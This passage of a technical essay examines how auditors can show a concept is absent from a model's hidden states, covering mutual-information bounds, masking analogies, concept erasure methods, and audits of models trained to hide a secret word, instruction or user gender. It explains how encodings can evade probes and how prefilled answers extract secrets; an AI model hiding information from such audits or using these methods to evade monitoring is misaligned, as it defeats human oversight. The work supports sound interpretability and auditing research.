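| Nearest neighbours | about 0.1 | about 0 |
| Mean-difference probe, new texts | 0.48 | about 0 |

Most neural estimators extend the classifier idea to pairs of high-dimensional variables, such as two images. They train a network T, called a critic, to give high scores to pairs that occur together and low scores to pairs matched at random. One version, MINE, uses

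I(X; Y) ≥ E[T over real pairs] − ln E[exp(T) over random pairs].

A few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, so estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. Another version, SMILE, limits the scores to reduce the variance, but it tends to overestimate when the information is large. InfoNCE cannot exceed the log of the number of examples it compares at once, about 7 bits for 128 examples. This limit doesn't matter for a yes/no concept, which carries at most 1 bit, but for such a concept a critic has little advantage over an ordinary classifier.

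The last option is to compress the hidden states first. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Internal Planning in Language Models* to study how far ahead language models plan. They trained one network to replace a block of hidden states with a single entry from a finite codebook, and a second network to reconstruct the block from that entry. They then estimated mutual information by counting how often pairs of codes occurred together, which works because there are so few possible codes. However, compression discards information, and the estimate cannot exceed the log of the codebook's size, so they compare values only within one experiment and warn that absolute values can mislead.

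The main risk for an absence claim is that the compressor discards the concept. Training for reconstruction favours whatever varies most. In the spread-out example, the topic accounts for 0.06% of the total variance, so a compressor could lose it completely with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Zero mutual information between the codes and the topic would then be no better evidence of absence than failing to find the topic along the first principal component.

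### When to trust a high-dimensional estimate

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain why the older methods give out. If the range of each variable is A and the finest detail of the distribution has size a, the number of samples must be far larger than A/a raised to the power of the total number of dimensions. In practice, they say, these methods often break down beyond about ten dimensions. They argue that neural estimators can succeed in hundreds or thousands of dimensions under three conditions:

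- The dependence between the variables has a low-dimensional structure, however many dimensions the data have.
- The critic is flexible enough to represent that structure, with an internal dimension that matches it.
- There are enough samples to resolve the dependence within the low-dimensional structure.

When the conditions hold, the number of samples needed depends on the hidden structure of the data, not on its number of dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues report reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples of variables with 500 dimensions each. They also report reliable detection on small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers, using fewer than 3,072 images.

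Their protocol includes checks that most estimators lack. It stops training early to limit overfitting, repeats the estimate on smaller portions of the data to see whether it drifts with sample size, extrapolates to unlimited data, and attaches a confidence interval. If the estimate doesn't stabilize, the protocol flags it as unreliable. They warn against compressing each variable separately before estimating, because this can lose the signal that the variables share.

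I think this protocol supports a positive result much better than a null one. A concept along one direction of the hidden state easily meets the first condition, but a linear probe would usually find it anyway. A concept stored as the parity of 20 noisy coordinates could also count as low-dimensional compared with 4,096 dimensions, yet a critic might never find it. The estimate would then be close to zero on 250, 500 and 1,000 texts, and so look stable. After a null result, the auditor has found no structure and so can't check whether the critic matches it. Only a planted signal of the same kind would show whether the estimator could have detected such a concept.

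### The limit of ln N, and the missing upper bound

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound is correct with high probability for every possible distribution, it can almost never be much larger than ln N.

The proof is easiest to follow for the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q), which measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q. Mutual information is the special case where p describes real pairs and q describes random pairs. Suppose someone knows p and has N samples from q. Let m be a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The divergence D(p‖m) is at most ln N, because m gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that p does. Yet at least a quarter of the time, N samples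 from m include no draws from p and so look exactly like samples from q. A procedure that is safe for m must therefore stay below ln N on most samples from q, even if D(p‖q) is enormous.

For mutual information itself, they proved that a lower bound with 99% reliability will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of samples, if N is at least 50. They also found an error in the published proof that MINE converges quickly. The limit matters when the mutual information could be hundreds of bits, such as when measuring how much of a long prompt a hidden state preserves.

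The theorem's limit on lower bounds hardly matters for a yes/no concept. With 1,000 texts, it allows lower bounds of up to 18.8 nats, while the mutual information between the hidden states and the concept is at most 0.69 nats. A probe with 99% accuracy gives a lower bound close to that maximum through Fano's inequality. Showing absence is difficult because an auditor needs an upper bound to show that mutual information is small.

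No useful upper bound on mutual information can hold for every distribution. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 labelled hidden states, all different, and consider two possible worlds. In the first, a fresh coin toss decides each label, so the mutual information is 0. In the second, a separate coin toss has fixed the label of each possible state in advance, so the state determines the label and the mutual information is 1 bit. Because no state repeats, the data look the same in both worlds. A procedure that is almost always right in the second world must almost always return 1 bit there, and therefore in the first world too.

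An upper bound below 1 bit therefore needs assumptions about the distribution. If both classes are normal with the same independent noise in every coordinate, the separation s determines the mutual information. As shown earlier, a probe trained on 5,000 texts per class can score at chance even when the best direction has an AUC as high as 0.61. Under these assumptions, that AUC corresponds to a separation of about 0.38 and at most 0.025 bits of mutual information. This bound is strong evidence of absence only if the assumptions hold. If the model used an exclusive-or or a variance code, the true value could be 1 bit with the same probe score.

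### Secrets split into random shares

Chip security testers have long worked on a similar problem. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it processes, so an attacker can record this consumption during many encryptions and try to work out the key. Each recording, called a trace, is a series of measurements at successive moments. Testers routinely compute the signal-to-noise ratio at each moment, which is quick and shows when the chip leaks information.

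Designers defeat this test with masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. For a secret bit Y, the chip draws a random bit x₀, sets x₁ so that the exclusive-or of x₀ and x₁ is Y, and then works only with these two shares. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Y is, so if the chip handles them at different moments, the SNR for Y is zero at every moment, however many traces the evaluator records. Without noise, the two moments together would reveal Y. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) explains that attacks on masked secrets must therefore be multidimensional, and that the number of measurements they need grows exponentially with the number of shares. It also uses Fano's inequality to derive a limit on the attacker's success rate from mutual information.

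If each share contributes +1 or −1 to its measurement and the noise variance is 10, an unprotected bit leaks about 0.07 bits per trace. Splitting the bit into two shares reduces the leakage to 0.006 bits, and splitting it into three reduces it to 0.0006. *Cumulant Expansion of Mutual Information for Quantifying Leakage of a Protected Secret* (2021) gives the general pattern by expanding mutual information in powers of the noise. Masking removes the early terms, and the first remaining term dominates once the noise variance is about 10 or more.

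These designs all have an SNR of zero, so the univariate test cannot distinguish a chip with two shares from one with three, or from one that leaks nothing. Evaluators need the multivariate information to distinguish them. If that information is at most B per trace, an attacker needs at least c/B traces, where c is a constant set by the required success rate.

### Bounding information from above

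Evaluators use the classifier-based estimate, computed on fresh traces, as their lower bound and call it "perceived information." CESCA Lab, a hardware-security group, attributes any shortfall from the true mutual information to insufficient data, wrong assumptions about the distribution, or both.

The upper bound comes from *Leakage Certification Revisited* (Bronchain and colleagues, 2019), and *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators* (Masure, Cassiers and colleagues) explains how it works. The bound uses hypothetical information, which is the mutual information that would hold if a fitted model were exactly true. This can be higher or lower than the true mutual information. For example, the independence model for neurons gives 0 for an exclusive-or, which is too low. But if the model is the table of observed frequencies, its hypothetical information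 is on average at least as large as the true mutual information.

The remaining uncertainty H(Y | trace) is a concave function of the probabilities, so averaging it over observed frequencies that scatter around the true probabilities gives less than its value at the true probabilities. On average, the table therefore understates the remaining uncertainty and overstates the information. The same upward bias makes binning a poor estimate, but it is useful here because it is always in the safe direction.

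The method would work well for an auditor who sorts a single reading into ten intervals. With 1,000 texts and an absent concept, the bound would average 0.0065 bits. This result doesn't extend to the rest of the hidden state because, by the data-processing inequality, the full state can carry more information about the concept than the reading does. The method also fails when applied directly to the full state.

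| Condition | Chip evaluation | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of the secret or label is known | Holds, since the evaluator can choose uniform secrets | Holds if the auditor balances the labels |
| Measurements are independent and come from one fixed distribution | Roughly holds for repeated traces from one device | Fails if texts are near-copies or the audit texts differ from those in use |
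| Measurements repeat often enough to fill a frequency table | Holds only for a few coarse measurements | Fails, since every text gives a different state |
| Noise hides part of the secret | Holds, since electrical noise differs from trace to trace | Usually fails, since the prompt and the weights fix the state |

The third condition is already a serious problem for chips. Masure and colleagues show that the upper bound converges to the true value exponentially more slowly as the number of measurements per trace grows, and their illustration stops at four measurements. With 4,096 coordinates and no repeated states, the table of frequencies always gives an upper bound of 1 bit. This bound is useless, but the last condition means that it is often correct, because what looks like noise in a hidden state is mostly other content of the text.

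Masure and colleagues respond by replacing mutual information with learnable information, the information that a fixed family of models can use. Perceived information bounds it from below. The upper bound comes from training information, which is the score of the family's best-fitting model on the same traces used to fit it. Its average is at least the learnable information, because the best-fitting model scores at least as high on those traces as the model that is best overall. With N training traces, the gap between the two bounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, at a rate that depends on the complexity of the family and not exponentially on the number of dimensions.

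This suits an auditor who wants to support the linear claim or the family claim. If the concept is absent and a linear probe with d weights is trained on N texts, training information averages about d/(2N) nats once N is much larger than d. With 4,096 weights and 100,000 texts, the auditor could say that no linear probe extracts more than about 0.03 bits. With 1,000 texts, some linear probe separates the training labels perfectly, and the bound is 1 bit. A subspace probe of 20 directions fixed in advance needs far less data, and 1,000 texts would give a bound of 0.014 bits for those directions.

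The auditor has to find the best fit without the penalties that normally keep probes from overfitting, because a worse fit could score below the learnable information. This is possible with logistic regression because every local minimum of its training loss is also a global minimum. Training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, so a low training score may only mean that the training went badly.

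## Removing a direction and probing again

An auditor can also edit the hidden states to remove a concept, either before sharing them or to see whether the model can work without it, and then probe them again. Either way, the auditor has to show that the concept is gone, which is an absence claim like any other.

The simplest edit is projection removal. If a probe reads the direction w, the auditor replaces each hidden state with

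h′ = h − (w·h)w,

which subtracts the part of h that lies along w. Since w has length 1, w·h′ = 0 for every text. The old probe now gives all texts the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. That would happen with any direction and any concept, so the old probe's failure says nothing about whether the concept is gone.

### A label written twice

*Refit the Probe*, by Yuhang Jiang, illustrates this with two coordinates. Suppose the hidden state contains a yes/no label y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction, w = (1, 0), leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the edited states reads the label from the second coordinate without error. The edit ruins the model's answers if its later layers use the first copy and doesn't change them if they use the second, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs the label.

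The example relies on the probe giving no weight to the second copy. A probe with a penalty on its squared weights would weight two exact copies equally, and removing its direction would erase both. But copies in a real network are unlikely to be exact. Suppose y is 0 or 1 and the copies have noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The best direction is then (0.994, 0.110), with an AUC of almost exactly 1. After the auditor removes that direction, a new probe still reaches an AUC of 0.98.

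Removing w changes the difference between the class means from Δ to Δ − (w·Δ)w, which is zero only if w is parallel to Δ. The best probe direction, Σ⁻¹Δ, is usually not parallel to Δ when coordinates have unequal or correlated noise, so removing it usually leaves some difference between the means.

### Refitted probes in trained networks

Jiang trained five kinds of small network: transformers, two versions of Mamba (a design that carries a running summary of the sequence) and two gated recurrent networks. Each had four layers with 128 numbers per hidden state. The networks learned three tasks that require tracking something along a sequence: whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity), how deeply brackets are nested, and the result of a series of permutations of three objects. Jiang trained each combination of network and task from four random starts, for a total of 60 runs.

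In each run, Jiang fitted a linear probe, removed its direction and fitted a new probe to the edited states. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's in 58 of the 60 runs. For bracket depth in the transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal, and for parity in Mamba it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed every direction that the probe used to tell several classes apart.

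The effect on the networks' own answers varied widely. Removing one direction lowered the transformer's accuracy on bracket depth by close to a third, while no network lost more than 4.9% on parity and permutations. The concept was still fully readable after the removal, so the size of the loss doesn't show here whether the model needs the concept, although researchers commonly take a large loss to mean that it does and a small one to mean that it doesn't. Probing once more after the removal is enough to check whether the concept is still readable.

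Accuracy can also drop only slightly because the removed direction accounts for almost none of the variation in the hidden states. Researchers often rescale coordinates to equal variance before fitting a probe, and converting the weights back can give a direction along which the original states barely vary. In a larger, pretrained Mamba model, the states varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one. Removing that direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but removing a large subspace eliminated most of the model's accuracy.

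### Removing directions until probes fail

If one removal isn't enough, the auditor can repeat it. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, works as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe to the current states and record its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every state.
3. Fit a new probe to the edited states.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing, or until a preset limit on the number of directions.
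5. Combine the recorded directions into one subspace, which can then be removed from the running model in a single edit.

Removing many directions damages a network regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compared each result with the result of removing a random subspace of the same size. The table gives each loss as a share of the network's accuracy above chance, averaged over four runs.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Guessing | Network's loss | Loss with random directions |
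|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM (recurrent) | 100 | 0.859 | 0.500 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.167 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.091 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On parity and permutations, removing one direction had seemed to make little difference, but removing the whole subspace eliminated most of the networks' accuracy. For bracket depth, removing 100 of 128 dimensions does damage whichever ones are chosen, so removing fewer gives a fairer comparison. Removing 32 of these directions lowered the transformer's accuracy by 0.83, while removing 32 random ones lowered it by 0.04.

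In the LSTM row, a new probe still identified parity correctly 86% of the time after the edit, although the network lost nearly all of its performance. The edit had damaged something the network relied on but left parity readable, so even a large loss compared with removing random subspaces doesn't show that a concept is gone.

One Mamba run on parity gave the opposite result. After 23 removals, a new probe scored 0.514, which is close to guessing, but the network solved the task as well as before. The removals were in the last of the four layers, so the network had little computation left to recover the answer. Parity probably survived in a form that the output stage could use and a linear probe could not, though the scores alone don't establish that. An auditor who relied only on the probe would have reported that parity was absent, even though the network could still solve the task.

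### Why the number of rounds is not a dimension

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the erasure count can change even when the concept and the information in the states stay the same. A count of 66 for parity therefore doesn't establish that parity occupies 66 dimensions.

Let S and N be independent standard normal numbers, and let the label record whether S is positive. The hidden state is

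h = (S + aN, N),

where a is a fixed number. Whatever a is, h₁ − ah₂ gives back S, so one direction contains everything the state holds about the label. A single edit also suffices to remove the label, because setting the first coordinate to 0 leaves only N.

The least-squares probe's direction is proportional to (1, −a). If a = 0, this direction is the first coordinate, and the procedure ends after one round. If a = 1, removing (1, −1) leaves the sum of the coordinates, S + 2N. The sum still depends on the label, and a new probe reaches an AUC of 0.70. The second round removes the sum, which leaves nothing of the state, not even N. The procedure takes two rounds instead of one because the two coordinates share noise when a = 1.

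Jin and colleagues found larger differences with a two-dimensional concept in an eight-dimensional state. Rotating the coordinates left the count at two, but stretching them unevenly raised it to eight for all 200 maps they tried. The count returned to two when they used the states' covariance to define which directions are perpendicular, though they don't claim covariance is the only correct choice.

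The count also depends on the amount of data and the stopping rule. In another test, a single two-dimensional edit would have removed the concept, but with 4,000 examples the procedure averaged 5.75 rounds. With 1,000 examples, five of 20 runs stopped after the first round. A high count is therefore weak evidence that a network spreads a concept over many dimensions.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued more generally that probing classifiers are unreliable guides for removing concepts. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) cite the 2022 paper's proofs and experiments as showing that iterative projection needlessly damages useful parts of the hidden state that are unrelated to the concept.

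The earlier example, with h₁ = m + z and h₂ = z + e, where m is the topic and z is formality, shows how a probe can mislead in this way. Removing the probe's direction, h₁ − h₂, sets both coordinates to about (h₁ + h₂)/2 = (m + 2z + e)/2, so h₂ now depends on the topic, which it did not before.

### Equal class means

Belrose and colleagues replaced this search with an exact condition. If every class has the same mean hidden state, and only then, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any loss that is convex in the probe's output, including the log loss used in logistic regression.

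Suppose first that the class means all equal μ. For a convex loss ℓ, Jensen's inequality says that the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average output. Therefore

E[ℓ(Wh + b, C)] ≥ E[ℓ(Wμ + b, C)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that outputs Wμ + b for every text. So every linear probe has a loss at least as high as that of some constant guess.

For the converse, take a yes/no concept with a share p of positive texts, and start from the best constant guess under log loss, which gives every text the probability p. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is then

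E[(p − C)h] = −p(1 − p)Δ.

If the means differ, this slope is not zero, and moving the weights slightly towards Δ lowers the loss. The constant guess is therefore not the best linear probe.

An edit therefore has to remove the mean difference, and many edits can do so. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit (a linear map plus a constant) that does it while changing the states least on average. For a yes/no concept it takes the form

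r(h) = h − Δ · [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ],

where μ is now the mean of all the states. The fraction reads the state along the best probe direction, and the edit then moves the state along Δ, the direction in which the means differ. The fraction differs by exactly 1 between the class means, so the edit subtracts exactly Δ from their difference.

In the formality example, LEACE replaces h₁ with almost exactly h₂ plus a constant. This removes the mean difference, and h₁ still tracks formality. Setting h₁ to zero would also have equalised the means, but it would have discarded the information about formality in h₁.

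Erasing a concept with K classes requires removing at most K − 1 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360, but a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

The certificate covers average loss, not AUC. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for non-medical texts, while for medical texts it is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. Both classes have mean 0, so the best logistic regression gives the coordinate zero weight, but ranking texts by the coordinate gives an AUC of 0.9. If both classes are normally distributed, equal means do imply an AUC of 0.5 in every direction. Otherwise, an auditor making a claim about AUC still has to measure it.

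### Means estimated from a sample

The theorem concerns the true class means, but an auditor can only equalise the sample means. Once those are equal, a logistic regression trained on the same texts is certain to do no better than chance. Jin and colleagues call the resulting AUC of 0.500 an algebraic sanity check. The AUC would be 0.500 even if the edit had missed most of the concept.

The spread-out example, with 4,096 independent shifts of 0.05, shows how much an edit can miss. With n texts per class, the squared length of the estimated mean difference averages s² + 8,192/n, as before, so the estimate points partly away from the true difference. Removing it leaves a squared separation of about

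s² · (8,192/n) / (s² + 8,192/n).

The last column of the table gives the AUC of a mean-difference probe trained on n new texts per class after the edit.

| Texts per class (n) | Probe refitted to the same texts | Best direction after the edit | Probe trained on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Removing a direction estimated from 500 texts per class lowers the best AUC only from 0.988 to 0.96. Lowering it to 0.56 would take about 200,000 texts per class. When the number of texts per class, n, is large, the remaining squared separation is close to 8,192/n, however strong the concept was originally. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for LEACE, with a residual proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples.

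Jin and colleagues therefore fit the edit on one part of their data, train a new probe on a second part and test that probe on a third.

The certificate also applies only to one distribution of inputs and one version of the model. Further training turned Nabi's probe direction by 64 degrees on average. If it turned a concept's mean difference by the same angle, and the noise were equal and independent, an edit fitted to the old model would leave about 90% of the separation in the new one.

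### Whether the model uses the concept

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes a concept from a running model and measures the change in its behaviour. The original version removed the concept by iterative projection. Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment on part-of-speech tags with both iterative projection and LEACE, editing one layer at a time. Iterative projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Since iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, much of the damage at layer 6 may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

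Linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. In a pretrained transformer tracking bracket depth, Jiang found the most accurate probe at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most harm at layer 7. The layer where a probe reads a concept best may therefore be a poor place to test whether the model uses it.

If a concept is erased from only one layer, later layers can also rebuild it from other token positions. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, fitting each edit to hidden states computed with the earlier edits in place. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older method that ignores correlations between coordinates. The last column gives the loss when predictions use only token frequency.

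| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The comparison with random directions supports this claim, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. After the LEACE edits, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a model that uses only token frequencies. Losing grammatical categories shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the drop in performance probably comes from the edits producing hidden states unlike any the later layers received in training.

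Erasing a concept may also change the model's behaviour by damaging other concepts. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this damage by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording how much worse a probe then performs on another. An auditor could report this measurement alongside the change in behaviour.

If the behaviour had not changed, the conclusion would have been even weaker, because the model might have been using a nonlinear form of the concept, as the Mamba run on parity probably did.

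### Leakage within groups

A concept can be readable within a subset of texts even when it is unreadable across the full set. Suppose 80% of medical texts and 20% of other texts are formal, and the value along some direction is 1 for formal texts and 0 for informal ones. The average value is then 0.8 for medical texts and 0.2 for the others, even if the value depends only on formality.

An edit that equalises these averages has to cancel the difference of 0.6. It can do this by removing formality altogether. If it instead keeps formal texts 1 above informal ones in both classes, it has to move medical texts down by 0.6 relative to other texts of the same formality. The edit then makes the topic readable among formal texts and among informal ones.

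He and colleagues prove in general that if two yes/no labels are associated, an edit that equalises the class means of one label both overall and within each group of the other must also remove the mean difference for the other label. They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, treating a collapsed lung as the permitted diagnosis and a chest tube as the private fact. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.89. After LEACE, an attacker with only the edited states scored below 0.89, which would pass a common privacy check, but among patients with the same diagnosis, the states still revealed who had a tube.

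The alternative to LEACE equalises the means within each diagnosis by removing at most two directions. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear probes had lost under LEACE, but by design it leaves the overall association in place. The right edit depends on whether the reader is allowed to know the diagnosis.

A variable can be completely independent of a label and still reveal it when combined with another variable. For example, if the label is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, each bit is independent of the label, but anyone who knows one bit can work out the label from the other.

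### Nonlinear erasure

LEACE leaves the hidden states unchanged when a concept's class means are already equal. In the earlier variance example, squared length would still have an AUC of 0.999 after the edit. The goal of nonlinear erasure is to make the whole distribution of states the same in every class.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a projection method called LEOPARD. It searches for a subspace in which the classes have matching distributions and discards the rest of the state. It compares the distributions with a kernel measure that is zero only if they are identical. The version in the table applies a form of LEACE first, because the search alone did not work well on strong linear signals. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that edit the states with neural networks. The figures are percent accuracies for neural-network probes trained after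 the edit.

| States and concept | Guessing | Before the edit | FaRM | KRaM | LEOPARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, gender | 50.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 51.8 |
| Biographies in BERT, gender | 53.5 | 99.4 | 58.8 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| Tweets, dialect as a proxy for race | 50.0 | 88.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 57.2 |

These are large reductions, but lowering gender accuracy to 54.1% on the biographies required cutting the state to 50 dimensions, which also lowered the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from 80.0% to 54.1%. With 150 dimensions, profession accuracy was 65.5% and gender accuracy was 55.9%. The test set has about 100,000 biographies, so a gap of 2.4 points above guessing is far too large to be sampling error.

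Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep more of the other information. They train an encoder to turn each state x into a code z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the label. They also penalize dependence between z and the label. If z is independent of the label and the decoder rebuilds x exactly, then z contains everything in the state except the concept.

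For the biographies encoded with BERT, their edit left gender accuracy at about 56% and profession accuracy at about 74%. With states from a LLaMA model, the figures were about 63% and 81%. Simai and colleagues call 56% approximately chance, although always guessing the more common gender scored 53.5% in Saillenfest and Lemberger's version of the data. The 63% for LLaMA is clearly above both 53.5% and 56%.

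Their proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. Gender and profession are associated in these biographies, so a code that predicts profession well must reveal something about gender. Some of the remaining leakage may come from this association, and better training couldn't remove it without also losing information about profession. Training also isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions.

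Belrose and colleagues report that edits designed to defeat a nonlinear probe that uses one kernel don't work well against probes that use other kernels. They conjecture that preventing every nonlinear method from recovering the concept, without destroying the hidden state, is intractable unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated, because a state could in principle hold the concept in encrypted form.

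The injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that projections have the same limit. Removing directions gives two prompts the same state only if their original states differed solely along those directions, which is very unlikely for any particular pair. The edited state would then still determine the prompt, so it would still have the maximum mutual information with any label that the prompt determines.

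## Testing whether a model holds a secret

The tests so far have compared texts that carry a concept with texts that don't. This comparison may not be possible with a secret. Suppose a developer trains a model to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about the word "gold" but never says it. The model holds this secret whether the prompt is about football, taxes or the game.

The label C is then "gold" for every hidden state the model can produce, so its entropy H(C) and the mutual information I(C; h) are both 0.

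The independence claim, the strongest absence claim set out earlier, is therefore true even of a model that uses its secret in every hint. A probe doesn't help either, because training one requires examples of at least two classes.

### What to compare the model with

One way to make the label vary is to train 20 copies of a model, each with a different secret word, and use a probe to predict the word from a hidden state. For a copy picked at random, the uncertainty about the word is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so the mutual information between the word and the hidden state is between 0 and 4.3 bits.

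Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B on five secret words, four copies per word. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. But hidden states from the same copy appeared in both the training and the test folds, so, as the paper acknowledges, the probes may have detected a signature of each copy instead of the word. With only one copy per word, an auditor could shuffle the word labels among the copies and a new probe would score just as well. With four copies per word, the auditor can train the probe on three copies for each word and test it on the fourth.

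An auditor can also compare the model with its version from before the training. The differences include everything the training changed, such as the rules of the game and the habit of refusing, so the auditor still has to find the secret among them. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divides hidden states into regions, starting a new region whenever a state lies too far from the existing ones. Of 21 models trained to hide a word, 19 had regions that the original model lacked and whose associated tokens were related to the secret. Rumbelow judged the matches by inspection and already knew the secret, which makes a match easier to see.

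An auditor with a list of candidate words doesn't need a second model. The auditor scores the same hidden state for each word, such as "gold", "moon" or "flag", and checks whether one word's score stands out.

### Stored in the weights or active in a reply

A secret word stays stored in the model's weights, but a probe reads only what the model computes from one prompt. The model has to use the word to produce a hint, but if a user demands the word itself, the model can give a standard refusal without computing anything about it. A probe of that refusal could find nothing.

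Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, provide the main evidence on this. They trained models to keep three kinds of secret:

| Secret | Model | Examples that use the secret | Examples that hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") | Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 150 |
| An instruction in the prompt, written in the Base64 code | Llama 3.3 70B | 43,092 | 5,000 |
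| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 150 |

The word models learned from conversations in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses, but the secret word never appears, so the models had to infer it. The gender models learned from questions such as how much iron to take, with answers that suit either a woman or a man. On tasks that require the secret, all three kinds of model did about as well as the original model when its prompt stated the secret.

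Cywiński and colleagues also mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data. In an earlier draft, they trained the word and gender models without this chat, and reading the word models' hidden states worked unrealistically well. A secret that a model learns in a short, narrow training run may therefore be much easier to find than one it learns during ordinary training.

A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret from a single exchange. It was told whether to look for a secret word, an encoded instruction that the model being tested was following, or the user's gender. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, and GPT-4 scored the best of the five for how close it was in meaning to the real instruction. The model being tested received either ordinary prompts, such as "Hint me" or everyday questions, or direct prompts that tried to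 make it reveal its secret.

### Reading the secret from inside and outside

Besides the exchange, the guesser received information from one method at a time. Four of the methods read hidden states from a middle layer. The first, the logit lens, applies the matrix that normally turns the last layer's state into scores for the next token. Each token has one row in this matrix, so apart from a rescaling, its score is the projection of the hidden state onto one preset direction. The second finds the tokens whose input vectors are closest in direction to the hidden state. The other two use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a large learned set. One gives the guesser written descriptions of the most distinctive active directions, and the other gives the tokens closest to those directions.

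The remaining methods generate new replies and check them for the secret. Some add noise to the hidden states, sample more randomly, or show the model many dialogues in which an assistant gives away secrets. Two others give the model the beginning of a turn to finish, either an assistant's answer that starts with words such as "My secret is:" or a user's guess.

The table gives the guesser's success in percent. Blind guessing would give 50% for gender.

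| Information | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Most similar tokens | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Autoencoder, descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
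| Autoencoder, tokens | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Noise in the hidden states | – | 1.4 | – | 16.8 | – | 57.1 |
| More random sampling | – | 1.6 | – | 23.0 | – | 59.8 |
| Many example dialogues | – | 1.5 | – | 18.0 | – | 56.1 |
| Started answer | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
| Started user turn | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

The word models' hidden states revealed the secret when the user asked for a hint, but hardly at all when the user demanded the word. The gain on hints came from the training, since logit-lens tokens from the original model lowered the guesser's success from 42.1% to 19.4%. Cywiński and colleagues say scores on direct prompts were low because a model can refuse without using its secret.

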